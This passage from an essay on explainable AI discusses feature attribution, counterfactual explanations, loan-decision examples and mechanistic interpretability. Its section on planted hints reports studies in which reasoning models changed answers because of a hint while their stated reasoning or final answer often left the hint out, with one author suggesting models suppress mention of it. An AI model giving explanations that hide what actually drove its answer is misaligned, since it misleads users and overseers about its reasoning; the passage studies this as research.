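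A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model could answer without it. Trinh and colleagues tried to use the scores to distinguish passages the model had been trained on from passages it hadn't. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

They call such scores unfaithful, which is fair if we want to know which passages contain evidence for the answer. But if we want to know what drove the output, a low score may be correct. The model would have given the same answer without the passage, so the passage is not a but-for cause. The passage and the information stored in the weights are each sufficient for the answer. The weights aren't part of the input, so no list of input features can include them, and deleting words can't remove the information they store.

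Passages can also be redundant with one another, so a list of the top few can be nearly sufficient without being necessary, as with images. For the largest model, before the extra training, TracLLM's top three passages alone recovered all the accuracy that the full context had added. Removing those three eliminated only 44 per cent of that gain, because the other passages could partly replace them. ContextCite's top three alone recovered 78 per cent of the gain, and removing them eliminated 19 per cent.

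### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text often looks like an explanation of the answer, and we can test it with a counterfactual. We ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer. We then ask again with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint made the difference, and we check whether the reasoning mentions it.

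Chen and colleagues ran a well-known test of this kind in 2025, with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detailed reasoning can still omit an input that changed the answer.

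Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer. With 498 questions and the same six types of hint, he found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5 per cent), followed by hints that gave a user's opinion (53.9 per cent). The low figures of 2025 were therefore not typical of all reasoning models. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

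The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

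Young had the models always pick the most probable token, which in principle removes the random draw, so fresh and fixed draws give the same result. But the test then counts only changes in the answer, not changes in probability. A hint that raises the probability of C from 0.49 to 0.51 can change the answer and so count as an influence, while one that raises it from 0.05 to 0.45 may not count. On Salmon's account, the second hint is far more relevant. *Thought Branches* (2025) works with the probabilities instead. It describes restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning to see where a hint begins to shift the distribution of answers. An unmentioned hint might lead to one obviously bad step, or it might slightly bias many steps.

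Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the usual conclusion from hint tests. In their tests of three small models, at least 80 per cent of the relevant reasoning texts failed to mention the hint. They argue that such a text may be incomplete but not false, because any short account of a huge calculation leaves things out, and the steps it includes may still have affected the answer. To check whether those steps mattered, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer for more than 20 per cent of the texts that hadn't mentioned the hint, and in one setting for 60 per cent. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it.

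This is a good argument against calling the whole text a fabrication. Another of their results is less persuasive. They sampled many reasoning texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion and the model was Gemma 3, the chance approached 90 per cent with 16 texts. But 16 independent texts would give 89 per cent even if each had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, and a user normally reads only one. For hints hidden in the formatting or in data attached to the question, sampling more texts hardly raised the chance, so a lack of space doesn't seem to explain those omissions.

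A hint that changed a model's answer belongs on any counterfactual list of the inputs that drove the answer, and omitting the hint is enough to make the model's explanation a poor substitute for that list. But the test covers only the hint that the experimenter planted. It doesn't measure how often models leave out ordinary words in the prompt that drive their answers, or check whether the other reasons they give are correct.

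### Counterfactuals written by the model

We can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. A model that has classified a patient as high risk might reply that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. This is easier to check than most explanations, because we can give the model the altered record and look at its new answer. The reply is *valid* if the answer changes as predicted and *minimal* if no smaller change would have been enough.

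*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tests this on tabular data, where the size of a change is easy to measure. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, leading models almost always proposed changes that altered their answer, but the changes were much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models generally changed too little to alter their answer.

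The small classifier shows how each mistake affects a list of inputs. For the output 1 on (1,1,1), the reply (0,0,0) is valid but lists all three features, although changing *a* would have been enough. The reply (1,0,1) makes a smaller change but doesn't flip the output, so it lists only *b*, which is not a but-for cause. We couldn't rely on either list, but we can still start from a valid reply and undo its changes one at a time, as with generated pictures, to remove the unnecessary ones.

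A model could produce valid replies without any special knowledge of itself. Most people could describe a patient who is obviously at low risk, and most competent models would classify that patient the same way. Finding the smallest change is a better test of self-knowledge because it depends on this particular model's decision boundary, and the models did badly at it.

Sampling complicates the check. In the company example, two independently sampled answers to the same prompt differ 48 per cent of the time. A flip after we change the prompt may therefore be due to chance, so we have to compare the probabilities before and after the change, run each version many times, or always take the most probable token.

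*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds a third standard to validity and closeness. It measures how many of the model's edits fall on words that people had marked as evidence for the right answer. This can expose a model that flips its answer by inserting something irrelevant. But if a model's answer depends on a word that no person would treat as evidence, a counterfactual that changes this word scores lower even though it correctly shows what the answer depends on.

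## Whether a list of features explains the output

Suppose deleting one odd word from a prompt changes a language model's answer. We then know that the answer depended on the word, but we may not know why. Philosophers disagree about whether such a finding explains the answer, and some doubt that anyone can explain a network's output at all.

### A derivation that nobody can follow

Erasmus and colleagues, who counted the full calculation behind a mammogram's classification as an explanation, hold that no network is too complicated to explain. Suppose we replace one premise of a valid argument with a thousand premises that together imply it. The conclusion still follows, so on Hempel's account we still have an explanation, although it is harder to understand. They argue the same for three other accounts: Hempel's statistical one, Salmon's later theory of causal processes, and a newer view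 on which we explain something by describing the parts and activities that regularly produce it. They distinguish having an explanation from understanding it, and in their view people who ask for explainable AI usually want explanations they can understand.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that this thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, because something always did. Páez thinks it is false if an explanation has to be a true account that someone can actually give.

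One of Páez's reasons is that many different settings of a network's weights can predict equally well, so we cannot establish which setting produced the output. This seems to be a mistake, because the engineers who trained the network have its weights in a file, even though nobody could work them out from the training data alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights exactly and can repeat any experiment on it perfectly. Páez's argument does apply to outsiders, such as the customers of a company that keeps its weights secret.

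Páez's objection about laws is better. Hempel required an explanation to include a law, and he did not accept a finite list of particular facts as one. A description of a trained network is a long list of particular weights. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the network's function also covers inputs nobody has entered, but the function would still describe only one particular artefact. Woodward's account avoids this difficulty because it requires only a generalisation that holds under some interventions. Páez says that a counterfactual account would suit networks better than the four that Erasmus and colleagues chose. They set Woodward's account aside because it requires deeper or more satisfying explanations, and they consider depth and satisfaction irrelevant to whether a thing is explainable.

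Páez also notes that their version of Hempel's statistical account uses facts about training to explain why a network's outputs are generally accurate, whereas Hempel wanted to explain single events. Prasetya (2022) considers a fifth account, on which we explain phenomena by accounting for many of them with a few patterns of argument, and concludes that networks are not explainable under this account.

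Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that the full derivation explains the output, a list of features may not. They describe interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, so the result still has to be an explanation. A bare list isn't one by Hempel's standard. For the small classifier, nothing about the output follows from "*a* is 1 and *b* is 1" alone. The output does follow if we add the guarantee that makes {*a*, *b*} a sufficient set, which is that the output is 1 whenever both are 1. Because the set is minimal, the argument also has no unnecessary premise like the one about John Jones's pills. A sufficient set with its guarantee therefore comes close to what Hempel wanted, at least if we are lenient about what counts as a law, but a flipping set or a column of scores does not.

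### Grounds for betting

*Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance* defends a kind of explanation that does not identify causes. After proving that Salmon's partitions are minimal sufficient statistics, Räz argues that statistical relevance can still help us understand deep networks. Woodward had earlier objected that such statistical information only gives us grounds for betting on an outcome.

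In the bank example, if rich people tend to apply on Tuesdays, knowing the day of each application helps predict the bank's decisions, even though the day plays no part in how the network makes them. Salmon can reply that income screens off the day. He has no such reply when two inputs always agree and the network uses only one of them, because both inputs then predict the decision equally well.

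The objection is weaker when the data include every combination of inputs. The data then contain the network's output for each combination, so we can look up what would happen if we changed any feature.

A summary of that record, such as the 3/4 chance of a 1 given *a* = 1, still gives only a probability, which is the same for (1,1,1) and (1,0,0) even though their outputs differ. This objection matters less to Räz, who asks how networks learn, than to someone who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan.

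### One list, two rules

White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, make a similar complaint about counterfactual explanations. They imagine Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate who earns $32,000. A bank's network rejects his loan application, but would have approved it if he had earned $35,000. They point out that this fact fits different rules. A change in his salary might make no difference until it reaches $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA.

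Two networks illustrate these possibilities. Network 1 approves everyone who earns at least $35,000 and nobody else. Network 2 does the same, except that it lowers the threshold to $34,000 for anyone enrolled on an MBA. Mr Jones is not enrolled on one.

| Change to Mr Jones's application | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Rejected |
| Income of $35,000 | Approved | Approved |
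| MBA | Rejected | Rejected |
| Income of $34,000 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Income of $34,000 and MBA | Rejected | Approved |

The list of features for Mr Jones is the same for both networks. In each, his income is the only minimal flipping set and the only minimal sufficient set, and the smallest raise that would get him the loan is $3,000. But if he can earn at most $34,000, the MBA would get him a loan from Network 2 and not from Network 1.

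Some lists would differ between the two networks. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition lets us imagine a higher income while testing the MBA, so it counts Mr Jones's not taking an MBA as a cause of his rejection by Network 2. Shapley values would differ too. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants earn between $34,000 and $35,000, and 10 per cent of applicants at every income level are taking an MBA. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, not taking an MBA has a Shapley value of zero for Network 1 and −0.0025 for Network 2. Mr Jones could not work out from that number that an MBA is worth $1,000 of income to him.

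White and Garcez conclude that we need an equation relating the features to the output, as well as examples of what would have changed the output. The case of Mr Jones supports them, because he can't predict the last row of the table from his list. The case also fits Páez's view that understanding is measured by what a person can do with what they know, such as correctly predicting what would happen if things were different.

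The case does not count against statistical relevance itself, because Salmon's explanation includes the whole partition, and the partitions of the two networks differ. In Network 1, the cell for approval contains everyone who earns at least $35,000, and in Network 2 it also contains the MBA students who earn at least $34,000. Neither Salmon nor Woodward offered a bare list of factors as an explanation. The case also does not show that we have to look inside a network, because we can discover the difference by running both networks on one more application.

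White and Garcez's own method, CLEAR, fits an equation to a network's outputs near a given input and checks it against real counterfactual examples. In one case, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's record to say they were married raised the output to 0.57. The equation had predicted 0.61, and CLEAR reports this error of 0.04 with its explanation. LIME also fits an equation but does not produce counterfactual examples to test it.

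These equations can be hard to read because they may include logistic functions, exponents and interactions between features. White and Garcez accept that a bank customer may only want to know which features mattered most. A list of features then serves as a summary for people who don't need the equation.

### Choosing a generalisation

In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) also builds on Woodward and explains why a single counterfactual often seems to be enough. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. If someone says the window would have survived a slower ball, we are satisfied because we guess the rule that glass breaks when hit above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, because the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but this answer leaves us puzzled until we think of gravity. Buijsman therefore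 requires an explanation to include a generalisation that covers both the actual case and at least one case with a different outcome.

Neither kind of set meets this requirement alone. A flipping set gives a contrasting case but no rule, while a sufficient set gives a rule that covers only inputs with the same output. Buijsman criticises the LORE method because it gives the rule and the contrasting case separately. LORE might report that the network refuses clerks under 26 who have an income of 800 and no car, and that it would approve them if their income were above 900. We don't learn what happens between 800 and 900. For the small classifier, the rule "the output is 1 if *a* is 1 and at least one of *b* and *c* is 1, and otherwise 0" covers every case.

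A complete table of a network's inputs and outputs would also satisfy the definition, so Buijsman needs a way to rank explanations. He uses three main standards:

- *Abstraction.* One network identified a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but got the picture right when the shovel was red or blue. "The picture is mostly yellow" is a better explanation than a list of yellow pixels, because the network would probably make the same mistake if other pixels were yellow. Abstraction can go too far. Yablo's pigeon, which pecks at anything red, does not peck because it saw "something red, or some food, or felt a tickle on the chin".
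- *Breadth.* Some networks recognise a tench, a fish popular with anglers, by the fingers holding it. A broad explanation is that networks exploit any feature that is strongly correlated with the right answer in the training data. This also covers a hiring system that rejects women.
- *Accuracy.* The generalisation should predict the outputs with as little error as possible.

Lists of pixels do badly on the first standard, which may be why they are often unhelpful even when correct. Breadth is a more doubtful standard for our purposes. The explanation of the fingers helps us know what to expect from networks in general and how to improve the training data, but it would not help us find which part of a particular photograph drove the output. Buijsman gives no rule for weighing breadth against accuracy, although he thinks a small decision tree can explain more than a larger and slightly more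 accurate one.

He supports his view with experiments on users. Van der Waa and colleagues tested a system that gave advice about insulin doses. People who saw two contrasting cases for each decision did no better than people who saw no explanation, either at identifying the decisive factor or at predicting the system's advice. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but no better at predicting the advice. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, people who tried to generalise from explanations based on Shapley values typically did so incorrectly.

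This is decent evidence that people do not extract a rule from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that giving them a rule helps them understand, since the rules did not improve their predictions. The rules in the insulin study were also a kind of counterfactual, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if the patient had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the rules were too narrow, because each applied to only one decision. A survey that Páez cites found user studies in only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, so researchers may often not know whether their methods help.

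Páez instead responds to such results by recommending simpler models, such as short decision trees, that imitate the whole network closely enough for a given purpose. Because these models are not strictly true of the network, he prefers to talk about understanding rather than explanation. This solves a practical problem, but the simpler model may be wrong about the particular output someone is asking about.

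### What a short list assumes

Lenders in the United States must give reasons when they refuse credit, and a list of features can meet this requirement. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that lenders usually give no more than four reasons. Under the official guidance, a lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short, so the list may include neither an amount nor a direction.

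The guidance suggests that a lender can choose the reasons by picking the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. Like Shapley values, both methods compare the applicant with a population rather than look for the smallest change that would get her the loan. A comparison with the average might reveal that a decision depended largely on race, which a search for easy changes may conceal because nobody can change their race.

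Barocas and colleagues describe several assumptions behind both kinds of list, including that the scales used to compare different features are meaningful. The scale can determine which feature goes on the list, as in the earlier example of income and savings. If one lender treats $5,000 of income as equal to a year of employment and another treats $10,000 that way, they may give different reasons even if both use the same network.

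Another assumption is that an applicant can change one feature and leave the rest alone. If a lender tells her to earn more, she may move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero. The lender may then refuse her again. Although its original statement was true, the lender had not told her which features she had to keep the same.

The remaining assumptions are about the network and the applicant's life:

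- *Stability.* Lenders retrain their networks regularly, so the advice may be out of date by the time she has followed it. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that lenders should honour it anyway, like a promise.
- *Steady improvement.* A network might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five. An applicant who overshoots the target could then do worse.
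- *Two outcomes.* A lender also sets an interest rate. The changes that would get her an expensive loan may not be the ones that would get her a cheap one.
- *No other goals.* Advice to stay in her job longer is bad advice if a new job would give her better health insurance.

Most of these points concern advice rather than explanation. If the bank retrains its network next month, the explanation of today's decision will still be correct. But the examples of the new job and the five-year employee raise the same problem as Mr Jones's case, because in both examples the applicant has a list of features but needs the rule.

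Barocas and colleagues note that giving people more examples, or a tool for trying out changes, would eventually reveal the model, which lenders want to protect. A short list also lets the lender choose what to disclose. For instance, the lender could describe the changes that lead to the interest rate most profitable for itself.

### Looking inside the network

Some researchers think an explanation has to describe the steps between input and output. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, aims to do this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for explanations that describe real parts of the model, make testable predictions and follow an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. They contrast these with statistically relevant explanations, where X explains Y if P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). By that standard, they write, the number of shark attacks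 could explain ice cream sales.

This is unfair to Salmon, whose rule would remove the shark attacks if temperature screens them off, just as it removes the barometer because air pressure screens it off. Statistical relevance still differs from mechanism, because facts about which inputs change the probability of an output don't describe how the network computes it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, the earlier network with two hidden units agrees with the small classifier on all eight inputs. The rule "Add up the weighted inputs and check whether they reach 0.5" is therefore behaviourally faithful to both networks, but it describes the steps of only the small classifier. We had to examine the other network's hidden units to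 find that *b* and not *c* caused its output for (1,1,1).

So we sometimes need to know the mechanism even to decide which inputs belong on the list. We didn't need to for Mr Jones, because his two networks behave differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that other kinds of interpretability are useless. Kästner and Crook (2024) go further in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, arguing that studying AI systems piece by piece doesn't show how trained systems work as a whole, which we need to know to make them safe.

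However, looking inside a network does not always settle how it produces its output. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams studied a network performing the same mathematical task. Each team produced a seemingly valid mechanistic explanation, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest judging such rival explanations by qualities such as simplicity, success in predicting new data, and how hard they are to adjust to fit awkward results. At least one team must have been wrong about the mechanism, so an account of the internal steps needs testing as much as a list of inputs does.

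Mechanistic explanations have other limits. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi define them, these explanations cover the model but not the sampling step. For a chatbot, they can explain why "yes" had a probability of 0.6, but not why the chatbot said "yes". They also depend on people being able to understand the concepts a network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture.

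### Different questions, different explanations

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that any one account of explanation is right for every purpose. We can explain a rainbow by deriving it from the laws of optics, or by following the sunlight through the raindrops. An engineer looking for a fault in a network needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust a prediction. Schuster and Boge accept the information bottleneck as a generalised form of Salmon's statistical relevance, and consider mechanistic interpretability close to causal explanation.

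Pluralism of this kind fits the cases above better than any single account does. Mr Jones needs the rule, an auditor may need only to know that race made a difference, and someone with two redundant inputs may need the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely agree, since they hold that the best explanation depends on what its readers already understand and what they want to do with it. But pluralism can become an excuse, because if two methods give conflicting lists, their inventors can always say that each answers a different question.

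Schuster and Boge try to prevent this with two tests. The first, *explanatory robustness*, applies only to methods with the same goal. If *z* is an input together with its output, and X(*z*) and X̂(*z*) are the explanations that two such methods give for it, then we want

d(X(*z*), φ(X̂(*z*))) < ε.

Here φ translates one explanation into the form of the other, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The function d measures how much the two explanations then differ, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The methods should also give different explanations for sufficiently different cases, since otherwise they might agree only because they produce nearly the same explanation for every case.

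Their other test, *explanation method robustness*, requires a single method to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Several popular methods have failed one of these tests. Some heatmap methods gave very similar heatmaps for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights. Some gave different heatmaps when researchers shifted every input by a constant, although the predictions stayed the same. In some studies, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed with each other.

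The failure with random weights is serious, because if a picture hardly changes when we destroy everything a network has learned, it can't be a good guide to what the network learned. The demand for similar explanations in similar cases is less convincing. Suppose a network approves an applicant if either of two test scores is at least 0.5. An applicant with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 passes because of the first test, and one with 0.49 and 0.51 passes because of the second. The applicants are almost identical and get the same output, but the correct lists of features have nothing in common. A method that gave them similar lists would be more robust but less accurate. Schuster and Boge let the tolerances vary with the context, which helps only if we already know where a network's behaviour changes abruptly. They also accept that consistent explanations can be wrong.

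Joshi and colleagues instead propose matching each claim to its evidence. They use Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung concerns whether two things are associated, the middle one whether changing one changes the other, and the top one whether a change would have made a difference in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

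The main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a pattern of internal activity predicts refusal, this shows only that we can detect refusal from it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, we can claim that the change has this effect under the conditions we tested, but not that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks. If we establish that a change would have caused a refusal for one prompt, we need a model of how the system works to extend that result to other prompts.

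The ladder of causation separates three kinds of claim about inputs that people often confuse. An association between a feature and the output in a collection of data is on the lowest rung, and the average effect of deleting a sentence from many prompts is on the middle one. "Mr Jones would have got the loan if he had earned more" is on the top rung. If the network is deterministic, we can test a claim like this by running the network on the edited application, but the result covers only that edit. One run at $35,000 can establish that Mr Jones would have got the loan at that income. To find out whether $34,000 and an MBA would have been enough, we would need another run or knowledge of the rule.
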